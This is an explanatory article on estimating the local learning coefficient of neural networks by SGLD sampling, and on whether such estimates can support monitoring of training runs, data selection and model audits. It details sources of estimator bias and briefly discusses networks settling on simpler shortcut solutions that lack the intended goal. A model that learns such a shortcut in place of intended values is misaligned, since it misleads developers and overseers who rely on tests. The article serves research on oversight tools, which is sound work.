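# How far sampling-based complexity estimates of neural networks can be trusted in training and oversight

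## What do these estimates measure, and how would they be used for safety?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a trained neural network is. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. Researchers estimate the LLC by sampling many small random changes to a trained network's numerical settings and recording how much worse the network performs. Some alignment researchers hope to use this estimate, and related measurements from the same kind of sampling, to detect differences inside networks that ordinary tests miss. This would require that the quantities being estimated are relevant to safety and that the estimates are close to their true values.

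### One function, many weights

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers in it, its weights. A language model, for instance, takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss scores how badly a setting of the weights w fits n training examples:

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w)

Here p(y_i | x_i, w) is the probability the network assigns to the correct output y_i for the input x_i, so the loss is low when correct answers get high probability. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples.

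Classical statistics assumes that different weights give different functions, and that the loss is shaped like a bowl around the best setting, rising in every direction. Neural networks violate both assumptions. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a minimal example with two weights, u and v, and loss (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the best settings form a line instead of a point. Large networks have many ways to change the weights without changing the loss. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes one that arises when a column of a weight matrix is all zeros. The matching row of the preceding matrix can then take any values, because nothing later in the network uses that row's output.

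A model with this kind of freedom is called singular, and the standard ways to measure complexity fail on it. Counting weights overstates how much the data constrain the model, and formulas based on curvature (the second derivatives of the loss) break down because the curvature along a free direction is zero.

### Complexity as a volume exponent

The LLC measures complexity by the volume of nearby weight settings that do almost as well as the trained ones, rather than by the number of weights. Suppose the trained weights w* are at a local minimum of the loss, and let V(δ) be the volume of settings in a small ball around w* whose loss is within δ of that minimum. As δ goes to zero, V(δ) shrinks roughly in proportion to a power of δ, and the LLC is the exponent.

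Two examples in the plane show the idea.

- For the loss w1² + w2², the settings within δ form a disc of radius √δ and area πδ. The area shrinks like δ to the power 1, so the LLC is 1. This is the classical value, half the number of weights.
- For the loss w1² alone, w2 has no effect. Inside a square of side 2, the settings within δ form a strip 2√δ wide and 2 long, with area 4√δ. The LLC is 1/2.

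When δ shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001, the disc loses 99% of its area, while the strip loses 90%. The strip has a larger area than the disc at every small tolerance, and in this sense the second solution is simpler. Directions can also fall between fixed and free. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses the loss w1²w2⁴, which is so flat around the origin that its LLC is only 1/4.

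Watanabe worked out the general law, which Lau and colleagues adapted to the neighborhood of a single solution. For small δ,

V(δ) ≈ c δ^λ (log 1/δ)^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity, often 1. The exponent also has a reading in bits: λ is the number of extra bits that it takes to specify the weights when the tolerance is cut in half. For a classical model with d weights it equals d/2; every free direction pulls it below that. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible relabeling of the weights leaves the LLC unchanged, as one would want from a measure of the solution itself. It does depend on the data, though, since the data define the loss, and one network can have different LLCs on computer code and on news articles.

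### Why the exponent matters for learning

The theoretical interest of the LLC comes from Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ(w), a probability density over weight settings, and reweights each setting by how well it fits the data. The result is the posterior. How much posterior probability a region around w* receives depends on the integral

Z_n = ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

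over that region. Minus the logarithm of Z_n is the free energy of the region (lower free energy, more probability), and for large n

free energy ≈ n L_n(w*) + λ log n

with corrections of order log log n. A rough argument explains the second term. After n examples, the settings that still carry weight are those whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. By the volume law they fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and minus the log of that is λ log n.

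If two regions fit the data equally well, the first terms cancel, and the posterior favors the region with the lower LLC by a factor of n raised to the difference in LLC. With a million examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of about a million to one. *Patterning* (2026) uses the standard name for this effect, internal model selection, and says the LLC determines which algorithm the posterior favors among those with equal loss.

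The posterior can favor a simple solution over a more accurate one until the learner has seen enough data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) works through this case. If the simple solution's loss is higher by a and its LLC is lower by b, the posterior favors it as long as n/log n is below b/a, where n is the number of examples. With a = 0.001 and b = 20, the simple solution dominates until the learner has seen roughly 250,000 examples.

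All of this holds for Bayesian learning, but large networks are trained by gradient descent, and Levine lists the link between the theory and gradient descent as an open problem. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an encouraging experiment by Carroll and coworkers on small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) that learn linear regression from examples in their input. During training, these networks first approached a general solution with a lower LLC estimate and later moved to a memorizing solution with a higher one, which is the order the free-energy formula gives as n grows. But SGD moves in local steps, so a basin's large size doesn't help SGD reach it if no downhill path leads there.

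The theory also relates λ to generalization. The expected error of Bayesian predictions on new data is λ/n to leading order, provided the new data come from the same source as the training data. Safety worries mostly concern inputs from a different source, which the theorem does not cover.

### From trained weights to a number

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with millions or billions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues get at the exponent through an average. They define a probability distribution over weights, the localized posterior:

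p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

The first term in the exponent makes low-loss weights more likely. Its factor nβ, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the loss affects the probability of the weights. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n, following a theorem by Watanabe. The second term pulls the weights back towards w*, with localization strength γ. It replaces the small ball in the definition, which is awkward to enforce in a sampler.

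The LLC estimate is then

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n(w) over the localized posterior − L_n(w*))

If small random changes hardly raise the loss, the estimate is low. Under the volume law, the volume of settings with extra loss below δ grows like δ^λ. If each setting with extra loss δ has weight exp(−nβδ), the extra loss of a random draw follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average by nβ gives λ. In the strip example, with loss w1² and a negligible pull, w1 is Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ). The average extra loss is therefore 1/(2nβ), and the estimate is 1/2, which matches λ. In a real network, the estimate depends on the choice of nβ and γ.

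To draw weights from the localized posterior, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step is

w_(k+1) = w_k − (ε/2) [nβ ∇L_B(w_k) + γ(w_k − w*)] + √ε ξ_k

where ε is the step size, L_B is the average loss on a small batch B, ∇ denotes the gradient and ξ_k is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. Without the noise this would be ordinary training with a tether, and the weights would settle somewhere near w*. The noise keeps them moving. With exact gradients and a very small step size, the visited weights would in the long run follow the localized posterior. SGLD uses batch gradients because a gradient over the full dataset at every step would cost far too much, and this brings one step down to roughly the price of one step of SGD.

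A complete run goes as follows.

1. Take a checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of the weights at some point in training. Call it w* and compute its loss L_n(w*).
2. Choose nβ, γ, the step size, the batch size and the number of steps.
3. Start the sampler at w* and let it run. The loss trace, the plot of sampled loss against step, climbs from L_n(w*) as the noise pushes the weights off the minimum, and then, if the settings are reasonable, levels off.
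4. Throw away the climb (the burn-in) and average the loss over the remaining steps. To save computation, Lau and colleagues reuse the batch losses that the sampler has already computed.
5. Subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.

Usually one repeats this with several independent chains and averages the results.

The last step multiplies a small difference between two similar losses by a large factor, so errors too small to see on a training curve can matter a good deal. With n = 1,000,000, nβ is about 72,400. If the loss at the trained weights is 2.500 and the sampled loss averages 2.503, the LLC estimate is about 217. An error of 0.0001 in the average would move it by about 7.

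### Three uses in safety

Overseers could watch a training run for hidden changes by estimating the LLC at regular checkpoints, then stop and test more closely if the LLC curve bends while the loss stays flat. The total loss of a large model falls smoothly even when single abilities arrive abruptly, so tests of an intermediate checkpoint offer limited assurance about the final model, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Only changes in the estimate matter for this use, so an error that stays the same across checkpoints cancels out, but one that drifts as the network changes could be mistaken for a real transition. In small transformers, changes in the estimates do coincide with known developmental events. However, Barez and colleagues note that this evidence is largely retrospective, because researchers match transitions to events after training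 has ended, and nobody has yet demonstrated a forecast of a transition before it happened.

Developers could also use these estimates to choose data or checkpoints. When two checkpoints have equal loss, a difference in their estimates is evidence that they differ internally, and perhaps a reason to choose one over the other. A more ambitious version, patterning, selects or reweights training examples to push the network towards a chosen internal structure. Measurement errors do more damage here than in monitoring because they affect the model itself.

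It is also unclear whether one should push the LLC up or down. Simple solutions, which have a low LLC, tend to generalize better within the training distribution, but they can also be misaligned. In the example of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, the simple solution is a shortcut that satisfies most of the training data without having the intended goal. Levine likewise points out that nothing in the theory implies that the selected solution carries out the intended behavior.

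The last use is as evidence in an audit, where someone outside the training team examines a finished model. Timaeus, the nonprofit that pioneered singular learning theory for alignment, announced at its founding that it wanted to create "understanding-based evals", tests that rest on knowledge of a model's internals as well as on its answers. An auditor might use the estimates to argue that two models with the same scores reached them in different ways, or that safety training changed little in a model's internals. Auditing is a more demanding use than monitoring because the auditor may have only one model and no training history to compare it with, the developer may have reasons to dispute the result, and a second team with its own sampler should get the same answer.

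### The argument over usefulness

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the fullest case for the research programme in a position paper that treats the LLC as one tool within a larger project. They argue that current alignment methods, whether fine-tuning on demonstrations of good behavior or training on human preferences or written principles, all work by changing the data that the model learns from, but that the data do not determine what the model learns. Many weight settings reach the same low loss, and some of them solve the task in quite different ways. These differences show up on inputs unlike the training data, so tests that resemble the training data cannot detect them.

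They then argue that the pull towards simplicity could work against alignment even if developers did everything right and the aligned solution were the unique optimum for their data. By the free-energy formula, a simpler, less accurate solution can still have lower free energy when the amount of data is finite. Human values are full of exceptions and fine distinctions, and a heuristic that mostly complies with them may need far fewer effective parameters. They conclude that developers need a science of how data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure shapes behavior, both to find out what a network has learned and to train it to learn what it should.

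They dispute the view that trial and error will keep working because it has so far, citing the steam engine, which began as tinkering but came to need thermodynamics once engineers pushed it to dangerous pressures. They also dispute the opposing view that networks are too complicated for such understanding, citing recent success in finding interpretable structure inside large language models, though they concede that the degree of understanding safety requires may still be out of reach. The steam engine is a decent argument for having some theory, but it gives little reason to think that singular learning theory is the right one, or that a single number per checkpoint captures enough of that theory to act on.

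Skeptics mostly accept the mathematics but doubt its practical value. Their most direct complaint is that the early experiments, which tracked LLC estimates in small transformers, matched them to the appearance of known skills that could have been tested for directly at each checkpoint. The experiments support the theory, but they do not show that the estimates help where direct testing fails, which is what matters for safety.

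A related doubt is whether these estimates would be useful for large models, which learn many things at overlapping times. If the behaviors that worry people are spread over many weights and build up through many tiny transitions, a curve for the whole network will average them into something smooth, with no visible bend. Researchers have responded with refined LLCs, which restrict the sampling to one component or one kind of data. According to Barez and colleagues, these take a lot of computation and have so far been demonstrated only on toy models. Even when a curve bends, researchers still have to find out what changed. Ji and colleagues, who want to combine these measurements with the study of network mechanisms, acknowledge that a change in geometry does not by itself identify the computation behind it.

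Defenders can reasonably reply to the first complaint that the free-energy formula allows for stages in which the loss barely moves while the LLC falls, as a network reorganizes into something simpler. Experiments have found one such stage in a small language model and two in transformers trained on linear regression, and an overseer with only the loss curve could easily have missed them. Similarly, Lau and colleagues report that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy in an image classifier, even though most of the training losses had fallen to zero. But test accuracy could be measured directly there too. To settle the matter, someone would have to use the estimate to predict an important behavior in advance, in a case that behavioral tests would have got wrong, and no such prediction exists yet.

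These estimates have become more feasible at moderate scale. Timaeus reported in its review of 2024 that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, and it aimed to affect the safety of current and near-future frontier models. Ji and colleagues list applications of LLC estimation and related methods to Pythia, a family of open language models, at up to 6.9 billion parameters, and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a network that scores another model's answers during training).

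As of early December 2026, no laboratory or auditor was publicly known to use LLC estimates to decide how to train a model or whether to release it. This is weak evidence that none does, since companies publish little about their internal monitoring. Statements from the programme's own leaders are stronger evidence. In June 2026, people from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched a joint nonprofit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*), which they later renamed Resolution. In its launch statement, the nonprofit conceded that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet managed to affect how deep learning works at frontier scale. It also said that singular learning theory might supply "the knobs", meaning when to intervene in training, but not their settings.

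Funding for testing this has grown quickly. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The money is spread over several lines of alignment research, including singular learning theory.

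## Does the sampler aim at the quantity it is named after?

Even if the sampler could draw unlimited independent weight settings from exactly the localized posterior, the LLC estimate would still differ from the LLC. This would remove sampling noise and step-size error, but the LLC describes a limit in which the allowed extra loss goes to zero, while the localized posterior has a finite width that depends on nβ and γ. The size of the difference depends on the shape of the loss around the checkpoint and can be calculated exactly for a few simple shapes.

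### What Watanabe's theorem guarantees

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, wanted to find a model's free energy without computing the integral Z_n. For any dataset, there is exactly one β between 0 and 1 at which the posterior average of nL_n(w) equals the free energy, and Watanabe proved that this β approaches 1/log n as n grows. Lau and colleagues took their β from this result, which holds only in the limit of large n. Finding the exact β for a finite dataset is hard, as *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) points out.

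For the LLC, the useful part of the theorem is more general. Let w_0 be the weights that minimize the expected loss on new data, and set β = β0/log n for any positive constant β0. Then, for large n,

nβ × (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w_0)) = λ + U_n √(λβ0 / (2 log n)) + terms of order 1/log n

Here U_n is a random variable with mean zero. Its variance is below 1 if some setting of the weights reproduces the true data distribution exactly. The estimate is therefore unbiased in the limit, with a variance of at most about λβ0/(2 log n). This randomness comes from which n examples are in the dataset, so running the sampler for longer does not reduce it. With λ = 200, a million examples and β0 = 1, the standard deviation is at most about 2.7, which is small enough for most purposes. In regular (non-singular) models the random term vanishes.

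The leftover terms of order 1/log n are more of a problem because they shrink slowly. Going from a million examples to a billion reduces such a term by only a third.

The theorem also requires that the weights lie in a bounded region with w_0 in its interior, and that the log-probabilities depend analytically on the weights, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. Networks built from ReLU units need not satisfy this, because ReLUs have kinks. All the best weight settings must give the same predictions, and as the weights move away from them, the mean square of the change in log-probability must not grow faster than its mean. These last two conditions hold automatically if the network can represent the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable they are for real data, but add that the theory's conditions are sufficient, not strictly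 necessary.

The formula subtracts the loss at w_0, which is unknown, so in practice researchers subtract the loss at the trained weights, which were fitted to the same n examples. Watanabe shows that this substitution is harmless for regular models but warns against it for singular ones, where the fitted weights can have a much lower training loss than w_0. Lau and colleagues saw no ill effect from the substitution in deep linear networks.

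The localized posterior also differs from the posterior in Watanabe's theorem, which covers the whole region of allowed weights and has no pull towards w*. Lau and colleagues argue that the average over the localized posterior follows an expansion of the same form, with some coefficient in place of λ. They conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but leave the proof and the exact conditions to future work. So nobody has proved that the computed estimate converges to the LLC, even with a perfect sampler.

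Some condition on γ is necessary because the pull toward w* makes distant weights improbable without ruling them out. If γ stays fixed while nβ grows, the loss eventually outweighs the pull, and the distribution moves to wherever the loss is lowest, however far that is from w*.

### The pull decides which directions count

Take a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h_i in direction i:

L_n(w) = L_n(w*) + ½ Σ h_i (w_i − w*_i)²

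The true LLC is half the number of directions with positive curvature, no matter how small the curvature is. The localized posterior is Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh_i + γ) in direction i. The average extra loss is therefore ½ Σ h_i/(nβh_i + γ), and multiplying by nβ gives the estimate:

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i / (nβh_i + γ)

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) derives a more general formula for bowls with a slope, and this is a special case of it. The ratio γ/nβ acts as a soft threshold on curvature. A direction contributes nearly its full ½ if its curvature is far above γ/nβ, ¼ if it is exactly there, and almost nothing if it is far below.

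Two invented networks with 1,000 weights each show how much this can matter. Network A has 100 steep directions with curvature 1 and 900 shallow ones with curvature 0.0001. Network B has 200 steep directions with curvature 1, and its other 800 are exactly flat. At nβ = 10,000 a perfect sampler gives these estimates:

| Network | True LLC | γ = 0.01 | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 496 | 275 | 54 |
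| B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

The low estimates for A can be defended. Moving along a shallow direction barely changes the loss, so an estimate that leaves it out measures complexity at a coarser resolution, which an overseer may prefer. But the estimate then depends on the resolution as well as the network, and it means little without the values of γ and nβ.

Published studies use very different resolutions. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 for an image classifier with 50,000 training examples. Their rule for β gives nβ of about 4,600 and a threshold of about 0.0002. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses γ = 5 and nβ = 30, giving a threshold of about 0.17. The thresholds aren't directly comparable because the loss functions also differ, but there is no reason to expect the two sets of estimates to count the same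 kinds of direction.

Cullen and colleagues study grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples early and learns the general rule only much later, often quite suddenly. They also tested how sensitive their estimates were to the sampler's settings by varying only those settings on one trained network. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude. The relationship between γ and the estimate was log-linear across several step sizes.

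They explain this by the volume of available weights, which they say grows exponentially as the pull weakens. The bowl formula suggests a simpler explanation. When γ is much larger than every nβh_i, the estimate is roughly nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures, so it is inversely proportional to γ. As γ falls, nβh_i exceeds it in more and more directions, and the estimate levels off. Cullen and colleagues conclude that exact comparisons between theoretical and estimated LLCs are complicated, and that anyone comparing two estimates has to keep these settings constant.

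Under a strong pull, the estimate also loses the main advantage of the LLC over older measures. The sum of curvatures, a standard measure of flatness, can change when the weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the function the same. In a ReLU network without bias terms, for example, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next changes the curvatures but not the outputs. The true LLC doesn't change under such rescaling. But Lau and colleagues note that their proof of this depends on taking the limit, and that the volume at any fixed tolerance can change. An estimate at finite nβ and γ can change too.

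### An error that shrinks only logarithmically

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, and the correct output is zero. The squared error is proportional to u²v², so it is zero whenever either weight is zero. The weight settings with low loss form a cross along the two axes, and the cross's area shrinks like √δ × log(1/δ) as the tolerance δ goes to zero. The LLC is therefore 1/2, and the multiplicity (the whole number m in the volume law) is 2.

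Cai calculated what a perfect sampler would report here. With nβ = 10,000 and a pull of width h = 2, which corresponds to γ = 1/4, the answer is about 0.43. When the pull centers on the point where the axes cross, the estimate is approximately

½ − 1 / (log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.58)

as long as nβ is large compared with γ². The second term is the effect of the logarithm in the area law, and it takes absurd settings to get rid of it. Raising nβ a hundredfold, to a million, only moves the estimate to about 0.45. To reach 0.49 at the same γ, nβ would have to be around 10 to the power 41. In the other direction, Cai's exact formula gives only about 0.19 at nβ = 30 and γ = 5, the settings of the grokking study.

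Errors of 0.07 add up, so they can matter even for real networks, where estimates run into the hundreds. If the loss is a sum of 1,000 products like this, each with its own pair of weights, the LLC is 500 and the estimate is about 430. Lau and colleagues found multiplicities above 1 in most of the deep linear networks they generated at random.

There are two partial remedies. Cullen and colleagues give the general form of the estimate for large nβ, ignoring γ, as λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ). They suggest estimating at several values of nβ, plotting the results against 1/log(nβ) and extrapolating to zero, though they list only one value in the settings for their own runs. Watanabe proved that one can also recover λ from the difference between the average losses at two temperatures, without needing the loss at w_0. Neither method corrects for the pull. In the bowl example, the two-temperature formula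 suppresses the shallow directions even more than the ordinary estimate does.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

So far w* has been a minimum of the loss. For a checkpoint in the middle of training this is almost never true, since training is still reducing the loss. The extreme case is a purely linear loss with slope g:

L_n(w) = L_n(w*) + g·(w − w*)

The localized posterior is then a Gaussian whose center lies a distance nβ|g|/γ downhill from w*. The average sampled loss is below the loss at w* by nβ|g|²/γ, so the estimate is

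λ̂ = −(nβ)²|g|²/γ

This estimate depends only on the slope and the sampler's settings, not on complexity. With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 100, a slope of 0.01 gives an estimate of −100, but a volume exponent can't be negative.

A real loss usually curves upwards again somewhere. If the pull is weak enough for the sampler to settle around the bottom of the basin, the estimate is roughly the LLC minus nβ times the height of the checkpoint above the bottom. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, the estimate for a checkpoint only 0.001 above the bottom is about 72 too low. This error is easy to spot if it makes the estimate negative, but nobody would notice if it lowered the estimate from 200 to 128.

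Cai measured this on five small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, with nβ = 10,000 and a pull scaled to the size of the weights. The table gives averages over the five networks. The last column gives a second estimate, which Cai computed from the variance of the loss over the same sampled weights.

| Training epoch | Training loss | Usual LLC estimate | Variance-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
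| 0 | 2.303 | −15,513 | 4,650 |
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 1,385 |
| 8 | 0.249 | −3 | 303 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 228 |

The value at epoch 0, before any training, means that the sampled weights had an average loss about 1.55 lower than the checkpoint, so the sampler had in effect trained the network. The usual estimate stayed negative through epoch 8, when the networks' loss had already fallen by almost 90%. Most of its rise from −3,161 to 253 between epochs 1 and 40 must come from the slope flattening, rather than from an increase in complexity.

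Waiting until the end of training helps, but the network may still not be at a minimum of the loss. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes training stop where the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel, so the loss alone still slopes there. When Lau and colleagues tested networks trained with such a penalty, they sampled with the loss alone. A classifier that gets every training example right can usually reduce its loss further by scaling up its last layer, so the loss may have no minimum at finite weights.

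Lau and colleagues suggest avoiding negative estimates by using smaller steps or shorter chains, which risks exploring too little, or by increasing γ, which risks masking the geometry of the loss. In their image-classifier experiments, they removed negative estimates and diverging runs by hand, and they report that there were too few of these to change the curves. That is reasonable for a research paper, but it removes only the cases where the slope was strong enough to make the estimate negative.

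The variance-based estimate needs no baseline loss. Under the volume law the extra loss has variance λ/(nβ)², so (nβ)² times the variance of the loss should also give λ. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, proposed this estimator and proved that it converges under the usual assumptions. Cai's version also subtracts the noise from evaluating the loss on small batches, which made up 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40. The slope biases this estimate too. For the linear loss, it is +(nβ)²|g|²/γ, which is the usual estimate with its sign reversed. This probably explains much of the early disagreement in the table, where one estimate rises steeply while the other falls. Even at epoch 100 the two differ by a factor of 1.6, although both should equal the LLC in the limit.

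### Do comparisons at fixed settings survive?

Researchers who use these estimates mostly don't defend their absolute values. Lau and colleagues say that for models without a known LLC, they find the estimates useful for comparing models in a shared context, varying one factor at a time. They chose the sampler's settings once for each set of experiments and kept them for every checkpoint. Cullen and colleagues do the same, and treat their estimates as correct only up to an unknown scale.

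This is a good reply when the error scales both estimates by the same factor. If the threshold γ/nβ hides the same share of directions in both networks, the ratio of the estimates is right even when both are far too low. Cullen and colleagues have some evidence that this happens. They derived a formula in which the LLC of a fully trained network grows linearly with the width of its hidden layer, and their estimates at fixed settings also grew linearly.

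But the factor need not be the same for every network. In the example of networks A and B, the settings are identical within each column, yet at γ = 100 network B looks almost twice as complex as A even though its true LLC is a fifth of A's. The comparison fails because the two networks have different mixes of steep and shallow directions. Training can change that mix, as can a different architecture or dataset, so the comparisons people want to make can fail in the same way.

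Differences in slope can also make comparisons between checkpoints unreliable. Two checkpoints from the same run usually lie at different heights above the bottom of their basins, so at a fixed nβ their estimates are off by different amounts. This makes the curve of estimates drift during training, which an overseer could mistake for a change in complexity. Computing the full-data gradient at each checkpoint would give some warning, and it takes little compute compared with a sampling run.

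When the weights grow during training, it isn't obvious what counts as keeping the sampler's settings fixed. If γ is constant, the pull becomes tighter relative to the size of the weights. Cai instead keeps the width of the pull proportional to the typical size of a weight, so γ differs between checkpoints. Both conventions are reasonable, but they can produce different curves.

Repeating the comparison at several strengths of pull is a useful check. Cai did this with four pull widths for the digit networks at epochs 1, 40 and 100. The variance-based estimate at epoch 40 rose from about 65 at the narrowest width to 840 at the widest, a factor of 64 apart in γ. Some of this rise may be step-size error, because the step size stayed fixed. The shape of the curve changed much less than its level. The estimate fell between epochs 1 and 40 in all 20 combinations of network and width, and rose again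 by epoch 100 in 19 of them.

Taken alone, that is decent support for relative comparisons. But when Cai subtracted the part of the sampled loss predicted by the slope at the checkpoint, the late rise remained in only 3 of the 20 cases. The subtraction is crude, and Cai treats it as a diagnostic, not a correction. Still, the rise may reflect the slope more than the complexity of the networks, even though it appeared at almost every setting.

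## How far does the sampler stray from its target?

SGLD samples only approximately from the localized posterior, however long it runs, because its steps have a finite length and its gradients come from small batches instead of the whole dataset. In simple cases, both spread the sampled weights too widely, so the LLC estimate comes out too high. A longer run averages out the chain's randomness but leaves this error, called the sampling bias, because the estimate converges to the average over the wider distribution.

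### A case with an exact answer

Suppose a model has a single weight u, its guess at the mean of n numbers. The numbers average 0 and have variance 1/2, and the loss on a number x is (u − x)². Averaged over the dataset, the loss is u² plus a constant. Because this loss is quadratic in one weight, the LLC is 1/2, and a perfect sampler with a negligible pull would return that value.

With exact gradients, the SGLD step becomes

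u_(k+1) = (1 − 2a) u_k + √ε ξ_k, where a = εnβ/2

Each step shrinks u by the factor 1 − 2a and adds noise of variance ε. In the long run the two effects balance, so the variance V of u satisfies V = (1 − 2a)²V + ε. Solving this gives V = ε/(4a(1 − a)), and multiplying by nβ gives the estimate:

λ̂ = 1/(2(1 − a))

That is 0.526 at a = 0.05 and 0.556 at a = 0.10. Cai ran this sampler with exact gradients and measured 0.5275 and 0.5549. The bias grows without limit as a approaches 1. Above 1, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than it started, so the chain diverges.

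Now let the gradient come from a batch of m numbers, with m much smaller than n. It is right on average but has a random error of variance s², which here equals 2/m. The step multiplies this error by εnβ/2, so the noise added per step has variance ε + ε²(nβ)²s²/4, and the estimate becomes

λ̂ = (1 + ε(nβ)²s²/4) / (2(1 − a))

This is a special case of a formula that Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015) derived for Gaussian models in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. The batch-noise term equals a × nβ × s²/2, which is a × nβ/m in this example. The long-run estimates at nβ = 10,000 are as follows.

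| a | Exact gradients | Batches of 1,000 | Batches of 100 | Steps to forget the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.556 | 1.11 | 6.11 | about 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.526 | 0.79 | 3.16 | about 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.56 | 1.01 | about 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.51 | 0.55 | about 500 |

The formula does not include the length of the run, so running longer removes neither bias. Smaller steps reduce both but slow the chain. Larger batches reduce only the noise term and require more computation per step.

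Vollmer and colleagues show that in this model the long-run mean of the sampled weights is exactly right at every stable step size. Only the spread is wrong, and the LLC estimate depends on the spread. Checking whether the samples center on the right place would therefore not reveal the problem.

In this example, the variance of a single-number gradient and the curvature of the loss are both 2. They are equal, as they are for any model trained on log-probabilities that reproduces the true data distribution. So nβ/m is a reasonable first guess, beyond this example, at how many times larger the batch-noise bias is than the step-size bias. With a million examples, β = 1/log n and batches of 1,000, the ratio is about 72, and at a = 0.05 the estimate would be about 2.4 instead of 0.5. Networks that fit every training example perfectly are an exception, because every single-example gradient is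 zero at the trained weights.

Raising nβ brings the answer a perfect sampler would give closer to the LLC, but with batch size and a held fixed, it also increases the batch-noise bias proportionally. The grokking study by Cullen and colleagues used nβ = 30, so it should have had very little batch-noise bias, but its target was far from the limit that defines the LLC.

Batch noise can also distort comparisons between checkpoints. Suppose the loss keeps the shape u² throughout training, but s² falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 as the model fits individual examples better. At nβ = 10,000 and a = 0.05, the estimate falls from 0.66 to 0.54. An overseer would see an 18% drop in apparent complexity even though the loss surface had not changed. Keeping the sampler's settings fixed would not prevent this.

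For singular losses there is usually no such formula. When Cai tried the same calculation for the product loss u²v², the equation for the average loss contained another unknown average, of u²v⁴, whose equation contained further unknowns. Cai therefore ran the sampler at a range of step sizes, with exact gradients and 100,000 steps per run. A perfect sampler would have given about 0.43. The average estimate rose from 0.30 at a = 0.001 to 0.40 at a = 0.05, 0.45 at a = 0.10 and 0.52 at a = 0.5. The low values probably come from chains that explored too slowly, and the high ones from step-size bias, so the errors cancel somewhere between 0.05 and 0.10. Cai chose 0.05 because the five runs agreed best there. This rule is sensible when the true answer is unknown, but it selects for low scatter, which doesn't guarantee low bias.

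### What the theorems guarantee

Welling and Teh's original version of SGLD (2011) avoids permanent bias by shrinking the step size during the run. In *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014) proved that averages weighted by step size then converge to the true posterior averages, even with batch gradients. The step sizes must go to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the chain can still travel any distance.

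To keep the chain from diverging, the theorem requires a function V of the weights that is similar to squared distance from a center and has bounded second derivatives. When V is large, gradient steps must reduce it on average. The squared lengths of the gradient and of its batch noise must be at most proportional to V. Since V can grow no faster than quadratically, the gradient can grow no faster than linearly.

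The sampler converges slowly. Under the best schedule, the step size at step k shrinks like k^(−1/3). The typical error after K steps then falls like K^(−1/3), compared with K^(−1/2) for ordinary Monte Carlo, so reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps instead of a hundred. Teh and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the shrinking steps, not to the batch gradients. They add that their analysis typically does not apply to high-dimensional or multi-peaked posteriors.

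The SGLD used for LLC estimates has a constant step size, which is the case that Vollmer and colleagues analyzed. Under similar conditions, they expand the long-run bias in powers of ε. The leading term is proportional to ε and contains a contribution from the covariance of the batch gradients. For a run of K steps they prove

mean squared error ≤ C (ε² + 1/(Kε))

where C depends on the batch size. The first term is the squared bias and the second is the random error of a finite run. Running longer shrinks only the second. The best constant step size for a given K is proportional to K^(−1/3), which gives the same rate as the decreasing schedule. So constant steps are not inherently worse, provided that longer runs use smaller steps.

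The expansion suggests a check that takes little compute: estimate at two step sizes and extrapolate to a step size of zero. In the bowl example, twice the estimate at a = 0.05 minus the estimate at a = 0.10 is 0.497, much closer to 0.5 than either estimate. The batch-noise bias is also proportional to ε to leading order, so the same extrapolation reduces it. This works only if both chains run long enough to explore and both step sizes are small enough for the leading term to dominate.

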